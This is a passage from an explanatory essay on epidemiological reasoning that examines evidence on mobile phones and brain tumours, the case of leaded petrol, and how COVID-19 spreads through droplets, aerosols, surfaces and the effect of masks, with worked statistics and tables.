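The largest study of patients was INTERPHONE, which IARC coordinated in 13 countries. Researchers interviewed people aged 30 to 59 who had developed brain tumours between 2000 and 2004, and compared them with people of similar age from the same regions. A "regular user" was anyone who had averaged at least one call a week for six months. The INTERPHONE Study Group (2010), in *Brain tumour risk in relation to mobile telephone use*, reported these results for 2,708 patients with glioma:

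| Group, compared with people who were never regular users | Odds ratio for glioma | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All regular users | 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.94 |
| First regular use at least 10 years earlier | 0.98 | 0.76 to 1.26 |
| Top tenth of users by number of calls | 0.96 | 0.71 to 1.31 |
| Top tenth of users by call time (1,640 hours or more) | 1.40 | 1.03 to 1.89 |
| 1,640 hours or more, all within the previous 1 to 4 years | 3.77 | 1.25 to 11.4 |

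The odds ratio of 1.40 for the heaviest tenth of users started much of the later argument. It is a small effect, with an E-value of 2.1, and the E-value for the lower end of its confidence interval is only 1.2. The odds ratio was also below 1 in eight of the other nine tenths, so anyone who takes the 1.40 at face value would also have to explain why lighter phone use seems to prevent brain cancer.

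The most likely explanation for the apparent protection is selection bias. Only 53% of the people invited as healthy controls took part, and phone users may have been more willing than non-users. For example, if 60% of people used phones, and 57% of users but only 46% of non-users agreed to an interview, overall participation would be 53%. Users would then be over-represented among the controls, and the odds ratio would be 0.81 even if phones were harmless.

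That bias would hide a real risk, so it can't explain the 1.40, but bad memory might. *Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study* describes tests that compared people's recollections with records of their calls. Heavy users tended to overestimate their call time, and people with tumours overestimated their use in the more distant past. In INTERPHONE, ten patients and no controls reported spending more than 12 hours a day on calls. A few exaggerated answers like these can inflate the number of patients in the top category.

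The bottom row of the table also looks more like the result of error than of a real effect of phones. Brain tumours probably take many years to develop, yet the odds ratio was highest, at 3.77, among heavy users who had started less than five years earlier. It was 1.34 among heavy users who had started at least ten years earlier. However, the higher figure is based on only 23 patients and 8 controls, so chance could account for much of the difference.

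The location of the tumours is better evidence that phones cause cancer. Among the heaviest users, the odds ratio was 1.87 for tumours in the temporal lobe, which is near the ear and absorbs the most energy, and 1.96 for tumours on the side of the head where people said they held the phone. A real effect should produce this pattern. But patients know which side their tumour is on, and this may affect which side they remember using. Among all regular users, the odds ratio was 0.84 for tumours on the same side as the phone and 0.67 for tumours on the opposite side. Phones surely don't protect the far side of the head, so some of the difference probably comes from patients misremembering which side they used.

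The Swedish cancer researcher Lennart Hardell and his colleagues, who have long argued that phones cause brain tumours, reasoned that if people who never used phones were a biased comparison group, it would be better to compare long-term users with recent ones. *Case-control study of the association between malignant brain tumours* reports that in INTERPHONE this gives an odds ratio of 2.18 (1.43 to 3.31) for ten or more years of use. The idea is sensible, but the new comparison group, people with one to two years of use, had an odds ratio of only 0.62 in the original analysis. That was the lowest for any length of use, so almost any group would appear to be at higher risk by comparison.

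Hardell's group also found higher risks in its own studies. *Evaluation of Mobile Phone and Cordless Phone Use and Glioma Risk* applies Hill's viewpoints one by one. Under "strength", it pools the heaviest users from INTERPHONE, a French study and the Swedish work, and finds an odds ratio of 1.90 (1.31 to 2.76). In the previous section's invented example, a relative risk of 1.90 has a Bayes factor of about 2.6, which would raise a probability of 1% to just under 3%.

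Results in this field depend a good deal on who did the research. *Cellular Phone Use and Risk of Tumors* (Choi, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2020) combined 46 case-control studies and found no overall association between regular phone use and tumours. But the odds ratio was 1.15 in the Hardell group's studies and 0.81 in those related to INTERPHONE, and chance does not easily explain either result. Phones can't both cause and prevent tumours in the same kind of user, so at least one set of studies must have a bias of that size. Choi and colleagues did find a higher risk among people with more than 1,000 hours of calls, which they regard as evidence that phones cause tumours. But these were all case-control studies, and most relied on people's memories.

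### "Possibly carcinogenic"

In May 2011 IARC classified radiofrequency radiation as possibly carcinogenic to humans. According to Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues in *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, IARC had limited evidence in people, limited evidence in animals and weak support from research on mechanisms. The human evidence came mainly from INTERPHONE and the Swedish studies. The classification covers radiofrequency radiation from any source. It concerns whether the radiation is a hazard, and IARC's full report, *Non-ionizing Radiation, Part 2*, does not estimate how large the risk might be.

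At the time, the only published cohort study followed Danish phone subscribers. According to *Ecological Analysis of Spatiotemporal Patterns in Brain Tumor Incidence*, glioma was slightly more common among male subscribers, but the difference was not significant, and longer-term subscribers had no greater risk. The study's weakness was its measure of exposure, because the researchers knew who had a subscription but not how much anyone talked, and they counted people whose employers paid for their phones as non-subscribers. Such errors make a real effect look smaller.

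Feychting and colleagues designed the COSMOS cohort study to avoid both problems. Between 2007 and 2012 they asked people in five European countries about their phone use, before any of them developed a brain tumour, and used phone companies' records to correct the answers. They then followed 264,574 people for about seven years. The heaviest tenth of users, with at least 1,908 hours of calls, had 1.07 times the glioma rate of the half who called least (0.62 to 1.86). People who had used phones for 15 years or more also had no clear increase (hazard ratio 0.97, 0.62 to 1.52).

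COSMOS is better evidence than INTERPHONE because having a tumour couldn't affect what people remembered. But only 149 people developed glioma, 20 of them in the tenth who used phones most, so the confidence interval still includes INTERPHONE's estimate of 1.40. The comparison group also consisted mostly of lighter phone users, so COSMOS would miss the harm if a few hours of calls did as much as thousands. Moskowitz, Frank and colleagues called the study methodologically flawed in a letter titled *COSMOS*.

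In 2024, Karipidis and colleagues reviewed the human evidence for the WHO, using 63 articles from 22 countries that covered several kinds of tumour and sources of radiation. For glioma, the pooled relative risk was 1.01 (0.89 to 1.13) for people who had ever used a mobile phone regularly, and 1.13 (0.91 to 1.41) for people who had used one for at least ten years. Risk did not rise with total hours of calls. The reviewers concluded with moderate certainty that phones probably don't cause glioma.

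When the reviewers left out one paper from Hardell's group, the figure for long-term users fell from 1.13 to 0.97 (0.87 to 1.08). They also left out five studies because their results were implausibly large, which gave 0.95. This second result is less persuasive, since removing the highest numbers always lowers an average. The studies with the lowest risk of bias are a better check, and they also gave 0.95 (0.85 to 1.05).

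Critics have attacked both the review and the reviewers. EMF-Portal, a database of research on electromagnetic fields, lists a 2025 article in which J. W. Frank and colleagues allege "serious flaws". Others object that many of the WHO's reviewers have ties to the commission that writes the international exposure guidelines. Karipidis is a member of that commission. Elwood and Karipidis report this criticism and add that studies with industry funding are less likely to find risks. These are fair reasons to want evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers' choices about which studies to trust.

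### The argument from mass exposure

National cancer statistics are one source of evidence. Hardly anyone had a mobile phone in 1990, and almost everyone in rich countries had one by about 2006. If phones caused much brain cancer, it should have become more common.

The same argument applies to any exposure that nearly everybody shares. If billions of people have been exposed and researchers are still arguing about whether there is any harm, the harm is unlikely to be large. Such fears may last because a warning about something everyone uses interests everyone, so people pass it on whether or not it is true. On this view, it makes more sense to worry about an unusual exposure, such as a chemical at one factory, because far fewer people have been exposed to it and there is less evidence of its effects.

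How much the statistics can rule out depends on how many people are at risk. Suppose a share p of the population is exposed and the exposure multiplies their risk by RR. The rest of the population has the ordinary rate, so the rate for everyone is the ordinary rate multiplied by

1 + p(RR − 1)

If a tenth of people have 2.5 times the usual risk, the national rate rises by 0.1 × 1.5, or 15%. In New Zealand, the rate of glioma at ages 10 to 69 fell slightly between 1995 and 2020. Elwood and Karipidis report that this is enough to "reasonably exclude" a 15% increase, even if tumours take 20 years to appear. Several different risks would produce an increase of that size:

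| Share of people at risk | Relative risk that raises the national rate by 15% |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.15 |
| Half | 1.3 |
| One in ten | 2.5 |
| One in a hundred | 16 |

The trend is therefore strong evidence against even a small risk to everyone, but weak evidence against a large risk to a few. INTERPHONE's odds ratio of 1.40, applied to a tenth of the population, would raise the national rate by only 4%, which is too little to notice. However, people who talk for half an hour a day pass 1,640 hours in nine years, so the group above that total must have become much larger. If 40% of people had reached it, the national rate should have risen by 16%. This calculation is rough because newer phones usually transmit at lower power, so an hour of calls in 2015 was probably a smaller dose than an hour in 1995.

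Other countries' figures agree with New Zealand's. Karipidis and colleagues examined studies from 12 countries in which researchers predicted how common brain cancer would have been if the case-control studies were right. One prediction was as much as 86% above the actual rate. Three of the studies found that a relative risk above 1.5 after ten or more years of use was not credible. Some types of brain tumour have become more common, especially among old people, while tumours of unspecified type have become less common. Better scans and changes in classification probably explain both.

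A lack of visible harm from a universal exposure is informative only if somebody would have noticed the harm. People lived among microbes for thousands of years without discovering that they cause disease. For brain cancer, there are good reasons to think that an increase would have been noticed. Cancer registries count the cases, and exposure to mobile phones went from almost nothing to almost universal in about 15 years, so rates before and after can be compared. Few other causes of glioma are known, and its rate had been fairly steady, so there was little else to hide an increase.

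Microplastics meet these conditions much less well. People's exposure has grown gradually for decades, and researchers have only recently begun to measure it. The suspected harms include heart disease, whose rate has changed greatly for other reasons. Changes in smoking, diet and medicine could easily hide a modest effect of plastic. Colon cancer has become more common in young adults, but so many things have changed along with plastic exposure that the increase is poor evidence about any one of them. The fact that everyone has swallowed microplastics and most people seem fine is therefore not a good reason to reassure people about them.

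### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol's harm was not obvious for most of its history. People sometimes cite leaded petrol as an obvious hazard, which makes it the best test of the argument.

American companies began to sell petrol containing tetraethyl lead in 1923 because it made engines run more smoothly. Sales were suspended after workers who made the additive suffered severe lead poisoning and several died. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. For the next half-century almost everyone in the United States breathed lead from exhaust fumes. In the late 1970s the average young child there had about 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, more than four times the level at which American health officials now recommend action.

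That much lead probably lowered the average child's IQ by a few points, but the loss did not show up in national statistics. Publishers of IQ tests periodically reset the scoring so that the average is 100, which would hide a loss shared by everyone. On tests with unchanged scoring, Americans were gaining about three points a decade for other reasons, more than enough to hide the damage. There was also no unexposed group for comparison. Doctors considered the lead in ordinary people's blood natural until the geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that it was about a hundred times the natural level.

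Researchers detected the harm by comparing people with more lead and people with less. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the baby teeth of schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns. After they adjusted for differences between families, the children with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least. The lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, at about the same time as refiners reduced the lead in petrol.

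Leaded petrol was harmful, even though millions of people had been breathing its fumes for decades by 1960. The argument that widespread use would have revealed any harm is much stronger for phones, because a diagnosis of brain cancer is hard to miss, while a loss of four IQ points is almost impossible to notice in one child. But leaded petrol is a good reason to check whether harm would be visible before treating its apparent absence as evidence of safety. It also suggests that comparing heavy and light users, as COSMOS did, is worthwhile even when the national trend looks reassuring.

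Phones could cause brain tumours without contradicting the trend only if the tumours take more than 20 years to appear. Lung cancer rates rose two or three decades after cigarette sales did. But the delay varies, and some smokers developed lung cancer much sooner than others. If phones caused many brain tumours, the earliest should have begun to appear by now.

### The rat studies

Animal experiments avoid the problems of memory and participation. The biggest, by the US National Toxicology Program (NTP), cost more than $30 million. According to Microwave News (2026), a newsletter on radiation and health, the NTP found "clear evidence" in 2018 that phone radiation can cause cancer in rats.

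That phrase referred to malignant schwannomas of the heart in male rats. These are rare tumours of the cells that wrap nerves. At the highest dose of one type of phone signal, 6 of 90 males had one, compared with none of the 90 unexposed males. The NTP also reported weaker evidence of gliomas in males. The results for female rats and for mice were unclear.

The exposed male rats also lived longer. ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026) reports that 50–62% of exposed males survived to the end of the study, compared with 28% of unexposed males. (ARPANSA is Australia's radiation safety agency, where Karipidis works.) Older rats have had more time to develop tumours, so longer life might account for some of the difference. It would be odd to attribute the tumours to the radiation without considering whether it also lengthened the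 rats' lives.

The rats' whole bodies absorbed up to 6 watts per kilogram, 75 times the whole-body limit for the public. ARPANSA thinks this would have raised their core temperature by more than 1°C. Any tumours might therefore have come from overheating, which doesn't happen to people using phones. But the 75-fold figure overstates the difference in exposure for the brain. A phone heats one small part of the head, where the limit is 2 watts per kilogram, so the tissue nearest the phone can absorb a third as much per kilogram as the most heavily exposed rats did.

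Mevissen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 animal studies for the WHO in *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*. They had high certainty that the radiation increased gliomas and heart schwannomas in male rats, mainly because of the NTP's results and one other large experiment. They pointed out that IARC had found limited evidence for the same two kinds of tumour in people, glioma and acoustic neuroma, which is a usually benign schwannoma of the nerve from the ear. The match is striking, though the human evidence for both has weakened since 2011. Mevissen and colleagues also warned that applying the animal results to people is "particularly complex" while the mechanism is unknown.

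Mevissen and colleagues didn't average the animal studies in their review because the methods differed too much. Researchers at Germany's radiation protection office averaged the more similar ones. ARPANSA's *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026) reports the resulting odds ratios as 3.3 for glioma (interval 0.46 to 23.84) and 9.11 for heart schwannoma (1.51 to 54.84). Because the intervals were so wide, the German researchers lowered the certainty of the evidence from high to low. Mevissen and colleagues conceded many errors in their review but replied that different strains of rat shouldn't be combined. Low certainty seems right for glioma, but the heart schwannoma result is harder to dismiss because its whole interval is above 1.

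Teams in Japan and Korea repeated the NTP's experiment and published their results in January 2026. Each team exposed 70 male rats of the same strain to radiation at 4 watts per kilogram for more than 18 hours a day, from before birth until the age of two. It compared them with 70 rats in identical equipment with the signal off and 70 in ordinary cages. Neither team found a significant increase in any tumour. The Japanese paper, *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity*, also reports no damage to DNA. Oddly, the exposed rats in Japan lived longer too, although those in Korea did not.

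Three critics, Ronald Melnick, Joel Moskowitz and Paul Héroux, replied in July. Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* (2026) quotes their conclusion that using only one dose and too few animals "systematically biased the study toward null results". With one dose, researchers can't check whether tumours become more common as exposure rises.

With only 70 rats in each group, either study alone could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose the radiation gives 4% of male rats a heart schwannoma, roughly what the NTP's figures would suggest at this dose, and unexposed rats never get one. The exposed group would need at least five tumours for a statistically significant increase, even on the more lenient one-sided test, and it would have that many only about 15% of the time. Pooling the two studies would raise the chance of detecting the effect to about 66%.

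The critics are therefore right that the new studies don't refute the NTP's finding. ARPANSA also accepts that groups of 70 animals may be too small to detect an increase in rare cancers. But two failures to reproduce a result are evidence against it. And the NTP looked for tumours in so many organs that chance would usually produce a few apparent increases. The animal evidence now seems a weak reason for suspicion.

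IARC has not re-evaluated radiofrequency radiation since 2011. Its advisers gave a new review high priority in 2019 and again in 2024, according to Microwave News' *IARC Again Asked to Review RF Cancer Risk, Just Not Right Away* (2024), but the second group advised waiting until at least late 2027. IARC's director had wanted to see the Japanese and Korean results first. The schedule IARC (2026) published in July runs to October 2027 and includes no meeting on this radiation. The "possibly carcinogenic" label therefore predates nearly all the better evidence described here, and it is a mistake to cite it as a current judgement of that evidence.

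In October 2025 the French health agency ANSES stated that it was "not possible to conclude" whether the radiation causes cancer in the brain and several other organs. ARPANSA's *ANSES finds no relationship between radiofrequency exposure and cancer* (2026) explains that this is the lowest rating ANSES can give. ANSES has no category for an exposure that probably doesn't cause cancer.

### How large a risk is still possible

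No study can show that a risk is exactly zero, but the human evidence does limit how large it could be:

| Evidence | People at risk | Best estimate of relative risk | Largest relative risk that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karipidis and colleagues' review | Anyone who has used a phone regularly | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Karipidis and colleagues' review | Users for 10 years or more | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| COSMOS | Users for 15 years or more | 0.97 | 1.52 |
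| COSMOS | Heaviest tenth of users | 1.07 | 1.86 |
| New Zealand trends | Everyone | None given | Below 1.15 |
| New Zealand trends | One person in ten | None given | Below 2.5 |

Bias could have made the limits from the review and from COSMOS somewhat too high or too low. There is less evidence about children. The largest study, MOBI-Kids, compared 899 young people who had brain tumours with 1,910 who did not, and found no increased risk.

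For ordinary users, an increase in glioma of more than about 15% is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Even a 15% increase would add only about one case per 100,000 people a year. The evidence for the heaviest users is weaker, and an increase of 40%, as in INTERPHONE, remains possible, which would add two or three cases a year per 100,000 heavy users. The most likely increase in both groups is zero, since the best human studies found no clear increase and nobody has found a way for the radiation to cause glioma. Anyone who still wants to reduce their exposure can use an inexpensive headset or the phone's loudspeaker.

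## How COVID-19 spreads

Researchers studying mobile phones could consult thirty years of cancer records, but in January 2020 health officials had only a few weeks of data on a new coronavirus and had to decide what to do before they could get much more.

### A small number that was doubling

When the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, it knew of 170 deaths from COVID-19, all in China, while flu kills at least 290,000 people a year worldwide. On 9 March, President Trump tweeted that flu had killed 37,000 Americans the year before and the new virus had killed 22, but by late May the virus had killed 100,000 Americans.

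The number of deaths so far is a poor guide to the danger of a contagious disease because each case can cause others. Epidemiologists describe this spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. On 29 January, Li and colleagues published an analysis of the first 425 confirmed cases in Wuhan. They estimated that R was 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.9) and that cases were doubling every 7.4 days.

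If deaths had doubled at that rate from 170 on 30 January, there would have been about 120,000 by 9 April. The WHO's count that day was about 85,000. The match is partly luck, because China had nearly stopped its own outbreak by then and the virus was spreading faster elsewhere. But the April count was still about 500 times the January one, so anyone who had judged the danger by the first 170 deaths would have greatly underestimated it.

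Growth was not inevitable. SARS, which is caused by a closely related virus, also had an R above 2 at first, but it died out in 2003 after killing 774 people. People with SARS were most infectious when they were obviously ill, so isolating them worked. People with COVID-19 often infect others before they have symptoms, though this was still uncertain in January 2020. The mechanism of contagion justified forecasting only that the outbreak would keep growing unless something stopped it.

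Waiting for better evidence was also unusually dangerous. If cases double every week, a three-week delay means eight times as many infections. On 14 January the WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" that the virus passed between people. But the investigators had not had long to look, and SARS was a good reason to expect that it would. China confirmed person-to-person spread six days later.

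### The 5-micrometre line

On 28 March 2020 the WHO tweeted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne". It said that the virus spread mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, and advised people to stay a metre apart, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands.

The WHO defined droplets as particles more than 5 to 10 micrometres across that soon fell to the ground. Smaller particles, called aerosols, could float and travel further. The distinction mattered because an airborne disease calls for ventilation and respirators (close-fitting masks such as the American N95 or the European FFP3), which were scarce.

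A particle's size does affect how long it stays in the air, but 5 micrometres is the wrong place for the line. In still air, a small sphere of water falls at a steady speed of

v = ρgd² / 18μ

where ρ is the density of water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, d is the diameter of the particle and μ is the viscosity of air. A particle that starts at the height of an adult's mouth, about 1.5 metres, takes this long to land:

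| Diameter | Speed of fall | Time to fall 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 5 micrometres | 0.8 mm a second | 33 minutes |
| 10 micrometres | 3 mm a second | 8 minutes |
| 20 micrometres | 12 mm a second | 2 minutes |
| 50 micrometres | 76 mm a second | 20 seconds |
| 100 micrometres | 300 mm a second | 5 seconds |

Indoor air commonly drifts at about 100 millimetres a second, so in two minutes it could carry a 20-micrometre particle 12 metres. The WHO would have called that particle a droplet. Most droplets also shrink as they dry, which slows their fall. A droplet threshold near 100 micrometres would fit the physics much better, and the American engineer William Wells calculated roughly that figure in 1934. *How did we get here*, an October 2021 history of the subject, concludes that neither the 5-micrometre threshold nor the assumption that droplets land within 1 to 2 metres is consistent with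 the physics.

The smaller figure probably came from research on tuberculosis. Particles have to be under about 5 micrometres to reach the deepest parts of the lungs, where tuberculosis infection begins, and people seem to have confused this limit with the size below which particles float in air.

*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the wider resistance back to Charles Chapin, an American health official. For centuries doctors had blamed disease on bad air, and John Snow had to argue against that theory when he traced cholera to water. In 1910 Chapin argued that respiratory diseases spread by contact and by droplets at close range, and that spread through the air was very unlikely. His view was a reasonable reaction to a bad theory, but it led doctors to treat any disease that spread mainly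 at close range as a droplet disease. Aerosols, like cigarette smoke, are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so both theories predict that people standing close together will infect each other most.

The WHO also noted, in a March 2020 scientific brief, that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had reported no airborne transmission. This is weak evidence if investigators looked for infections mainly among people who had been close to a patient, because they would have missed most infections among people who had not been close to one.

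### A choir practice

On 10 March 2020, 61 members of the Skagit Valley Chorale met in Mount Vernon, Washington, and sang for most of two and a half hours. One of them had been ill with cold-like symptoms for three days. Hamner and colleagues at the county health department reported in May that 53 of the singers, including that one, had COVID-19. Tests confirmed 33 of the cases, the other 20 were classed as probable, and two of the singers died.

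Excluding the singer with the cold, who may have been the source, 52 of the 60 people at the practice fell ill (87%). Of 21 members who had attended only the previous week's practice, one fell ill (5%). The relative risk of about 18 leaves little doubt that people caught the virus at the later practice, but it doesn't show how.

Hamner and colleagues mentioned several possible routes. The singers had sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs, and singing may have released more aerosol than usual. Miller and colleagues, who included several aerosol scientists, argued later that year that aerosols were the best explanation. The singers had used hand sanitiser and avoided handshakes, and one person is unlikely to have sprayed droplets directly onto 52 others, most of whom must have been sitting out of range. The aerosol explanation seems right, but one outbreak chosen because it was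 extraordinary can't show how most people catch the virus.

Researchers drew different conclusions from an outbreak in a restaurant in Guangzhou. After an infected customer had lunch there on 24 January 2020, nine other people from three families at neighbouring tables proved to be infected. Lu and colleagues thought the air conditioner had blown droplets from table to table. A team led by the engineer Yuguo Li studied video of the lunch and released a tracer gas in the room. They found that the restaurant had received about one litre of outdoor air per person per second, a tenth of what engineers often recommend, and that the gas collected around the three tables. They concluded that the virus had built up in the air.

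Comparisons of indoor and outdoor spread provided a better test, because the two theories predict different effect sizes. A large droplet falls just as quickly in a park as in an office, but a breeze disperses aerosols. Nishiura and colleagues examined 110 early cases in Japan and estimated that the odds of passing on the virus were 18.7 times as high in closed spaces as in the open air (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 57.9). Qian and colleagues examined 318 Chinese outbreaks with at least three cases each and found that all had occurred indoors.

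These numbers probably overstate how much more easily COVID-19 spreads indoors than outdoors. People spend most of their time indoors, they tend to sit closer together there, and a contact tracer can find someone's dinner companions more easily than a stranger from the park. But a bias would have to be very large to produce a ratio of 18.7, and the droplet theory doesn't obviously explain a ratio that high.

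Supporters of the droplet theory also argued from effect size. In July 2020 Klompas, Baker and Rhee pointed out in *JAMA* that a person with COVID-19 infected two or three others on average, about as many as with flu, while a person with measles, which everyone agrees is airborne, can infect more than a dozen. They thought this counted against aerosols as the main route. But an airborne disease need not be very contagious. Tuberculosis is airborne and usually spreads slowly, because contagion also depends on how much of the germ people breathe out and how much it takes to infect someone.

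Others wanted someone to grow live virus from air samples. In a WHO-funded review in early 2021, Heneghan, Jefferson and colleagues said that firm conclusions about airborne spread were impossible because so few researchers had done this. Greenhalgh and colleagues replied in *The Lancet* that some had, and that nobody had ever grown the virus that causes measles, an airborne disease, from room air. They also cited infections between people in separate rooms of quarantine hotels, and experiments in which animals infected others whose cages were connected to theirs only by an air duct.

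By then the theory of airborne spread had a known mechanism, large effects and several independent kinds of evidence. Most of this was available by the summer of 2020, and some people had concluded earlier that the virus was airborne. Barry Jones, who chaired a group campaigning for better protection of health workers, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a panel of British scientists had advised the government's emergency committee on 14 April 2020 that aerosol spread was likely and that the dividing line between aerosols and droplets should be 100 micrometres. He said this advice "was ignored".

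The WHO changed its position in stages:

| Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | COVID-19 is not airborne. |
| 9 July 2020 | Short-range aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms cannot be ruled out. |
| 30 April 2021 | People can catch the virus by inhaling aerosols, usually at close range but also further away in badly ventilated or crowded rooms. |
| 23 December 2021 | The WHO's public advice uses the word "airborne" for spread at longer range. |
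| 18 April 2024 | New terms replace the division between droplets and aerosols. |

The July 2020 statement came three days after an open letter that 239 scientists supported. In a 2022 interview, Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, said the agency should have called the virus airborne much earlier.

The WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) calls everything an infected person breathes or coughs out "infectious respiratory particles". Becker's Hospital Review's *WHO updates terminology for airborne diseases* quotes the WHO as saying that "no single cutoff points should be applied" to their size. The WHO report distinguishes inhaling the particles from having them land directly in the mouth, nose or eyes. Yuguo Li, who had studied the Guangzhou restaurant and co-chaired the working group, said in CIDRAP's *Global health groups propose new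 terminology for pathogens* that agreement had not been easy. The WHO left the practical implications for a later stage.

### Surfaces

Transmission through surfaces also had a plausible mechanism. An infected person coughs on a door handle, and someone else touches it and then their own nose. On 17 March 2020, van Doremalen and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had found live virus on plastic and steel up to three days after putting it there. They also found live virus in an aerosol throughout a separate three-hour test.

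Officials treated the two results very differently. The WHO's March brief objected that the researchers had made the aerosol with a high-powered machine, which does not reproduce a human cough. The criticism was fair, but the surface test was artificial too. The researchers had put a measured dose of virus on each surface, and critics soon argued that the dose was far more than a cough would leave.

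The step the researchers tested was real, but infection requires several more. To use invented fractions, if a tenth of the virus on a handle is still infectious when someone touches it, a tenth of that sticks to the finger, and a tenth of that reaches the nose, only a thousandth of the original virus arrives. In a Massachusetts town, Harvey and colleagues swabbed door handles, crossing buttons and other things people often touch. They found the virus's genetic material in 8% of 348 samples, but estimated that the chance of infection from touching one of these surfaces was below 5 in 10,000. In April 2021 the American public health agency, the CDC, put the risk at generally less than 1 in 10,000 per contact.

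The share of infections that comes from surfaces depends on how many things people touch as well as the risk per touch. Estimates of that share come from models and vary. Jones, an American exposure scientist, estimated that contact accounted for about 8% of the infection risk to health workers caring for patients. Azimi and colleagues modelled the outbreak on the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship and estimated that about 30% of infections came from surfaces, though with great uncertainty. In *Update on Transmission and Environmental and Behavioural Mitigation Strategies*, a joint paper from autumn 2021, the British government advisory groups EMG and NERVTAG judged infection by inhalation more likely than infection from surfaces but advised precautions against both.

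Cleaning surfaces was sensible in March 2020, when little was known and the virus might well have spread that way, but it made less sense a year later. New York closed its subway for part of every night from May 2020 to May 2021, largely so that workers could disinfect the trains.

### Masks in the laboratory and in villages

If people catch the virus mainly from what others breathe out, a mask should help. Lindsley and colleagues at the CDC put masks on a machine that simulates coughing. An N95 respirator blocked 99% of the aerosol, a medical mask 59%, a cloth mask 51% and a plastic face shield 2%.

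People who doubted masks also argued from mechanism. Some said that the virus was too small for a mask to catch, but a filter only has to catch the particle that carries the virus, which is usually much bigger, and good filters also catch most particles as small as the virus itself. Others suggested that people in masks would touch their faces more or take more risks. In the comments on *How did the international public health establishment fail us on covid*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, readers proposed mechanisms both for and against masks without much evidence for any of them. Writers giving advice on babies' sleeping position could similarly explain why either position was dangerous.

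The first randomised trial of masks against COVID-19 took place in Denmark in spring 2020. Bundgaard and colleagues advised about 3,000 people to wear surgical masks outside the home, and compared them with about 3,000 who weren't given this advice. After a month, 1.8% of the mask group had become infected, compared with 2.1% of the others, an odds ratio of 0.82 (0.54 to 1.23). That interval includes everything from a large benefit to a moderate harm, so the trial didn't show that masks don't work, although many people took it that way. If masks reduced infections from 2% to 1.7%, a trial would need about 32,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This trial also couldn't measure how well masks protect other people, because hardly anyone the participants met was wearing one.

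Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues dealt with both problems by randomising whole villages. Their trial ran from November 2020 to April 2021 and included 342,183 adults in 600 villages in Bangladesh. In half of the villages, staff gave out free masks, asked local leaders to wear them, and reminded people in the street to put them on. Two-thirds of these villages received surgical masks and the others cloth ones. Observers saw 42% of people wearing masks properly in the villages given masks, compared with 13% in the villages that weren't.

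The researchers counted people who reported COVID-like symptoms and then had antibodies to the virus in their blood:

| Villages | Relative risk, compared with villages without the campaign | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All villages with masks | 0.91 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Surgical masks | 0.89 | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| Cloth masks | 0.94 | 0.78 to 1.10 |
| Surgical masks, people aged 60 and over | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.85 |

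The campaign persuaded an extra 29% of people to wear masks, which probably reduced symptomatic infections by about a tenth. Nobody knows whether the benefit is proportional to mask wearing, but if it is, having everyone wear a mask rather than no one would prevent about a third of symptomatic infections.

This trial was randomised, but it had a weakness that could have biased its result. Chikina, Pegden and Recht pointed out in 2022 that the two groups differed by only 20 infected people, with 1,086 in the villages given masks and 1,106 in the others. The infection rates differed mainly because staff, who knew which villages were receiving masks, had enrolled about 9% more people in those villages. If the extra people were healthier or less likely to report symptoms, that could account for much of the result. The villagers also knew whether they had been given masks, which could have biased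 their symptom reports.

In January 2023 Jefferson and colleagues updated a Cochrane review of measures against respiratory viruses. They pooled trials that compared medical masks with no masks, and found a relative risk of 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) for illness resembling flu or COVID-19 and 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) for laboratory-confirmed infections. Most of the trials predated the pandemic, and only the Danish and Bangladeshi ones concerned COVID-19.

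Tom Jefferson, the Cochrane review's lead author, told an interviewer that there was "just no evidence" that masks made any difference. On 10 March 2023 Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, called the claim that the review showed masks don't work "inaccurate and misleading". She said the review had examined whether programmes to promote masks slow the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive.

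Soares-Weiser's reading fits the numbers better. Many people in the mask groups didn't wear their masks consistently, so the trials are poor evidence about how much a mask helps someone who does. They are much better evidence about what happens when officials hand out masks and ask people to wear them, and a large benefit from that looks unlikely, at least in conditions like those of the trials. A later Norwegian trial by Solberg and colleagues (2024) was more favourable. Of the people asked to wear masks in public for two weeks, 8.9% reported a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of the others. But the participants knew which group they were in and diagnosed themselves.

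### Why 15% can matter

When a disease is contagious, a measure that directly prevents only 15% of infections reduces total cases by more than 15%, because each prevented infection also prevents the infections it would have led to.

Suppose R is 1.2 and masks cut transmission by 15%. R falls to 1.2 × 0.85, or 1.02. Starting from 100 cases, the number of new cases in each generation of infections is:

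| Generation | R = 1.2 | R = 1.02 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 102 | 15% |
| 5 | 249 | 110 | 56% |
| 10 | 619 | 122 | 80% |

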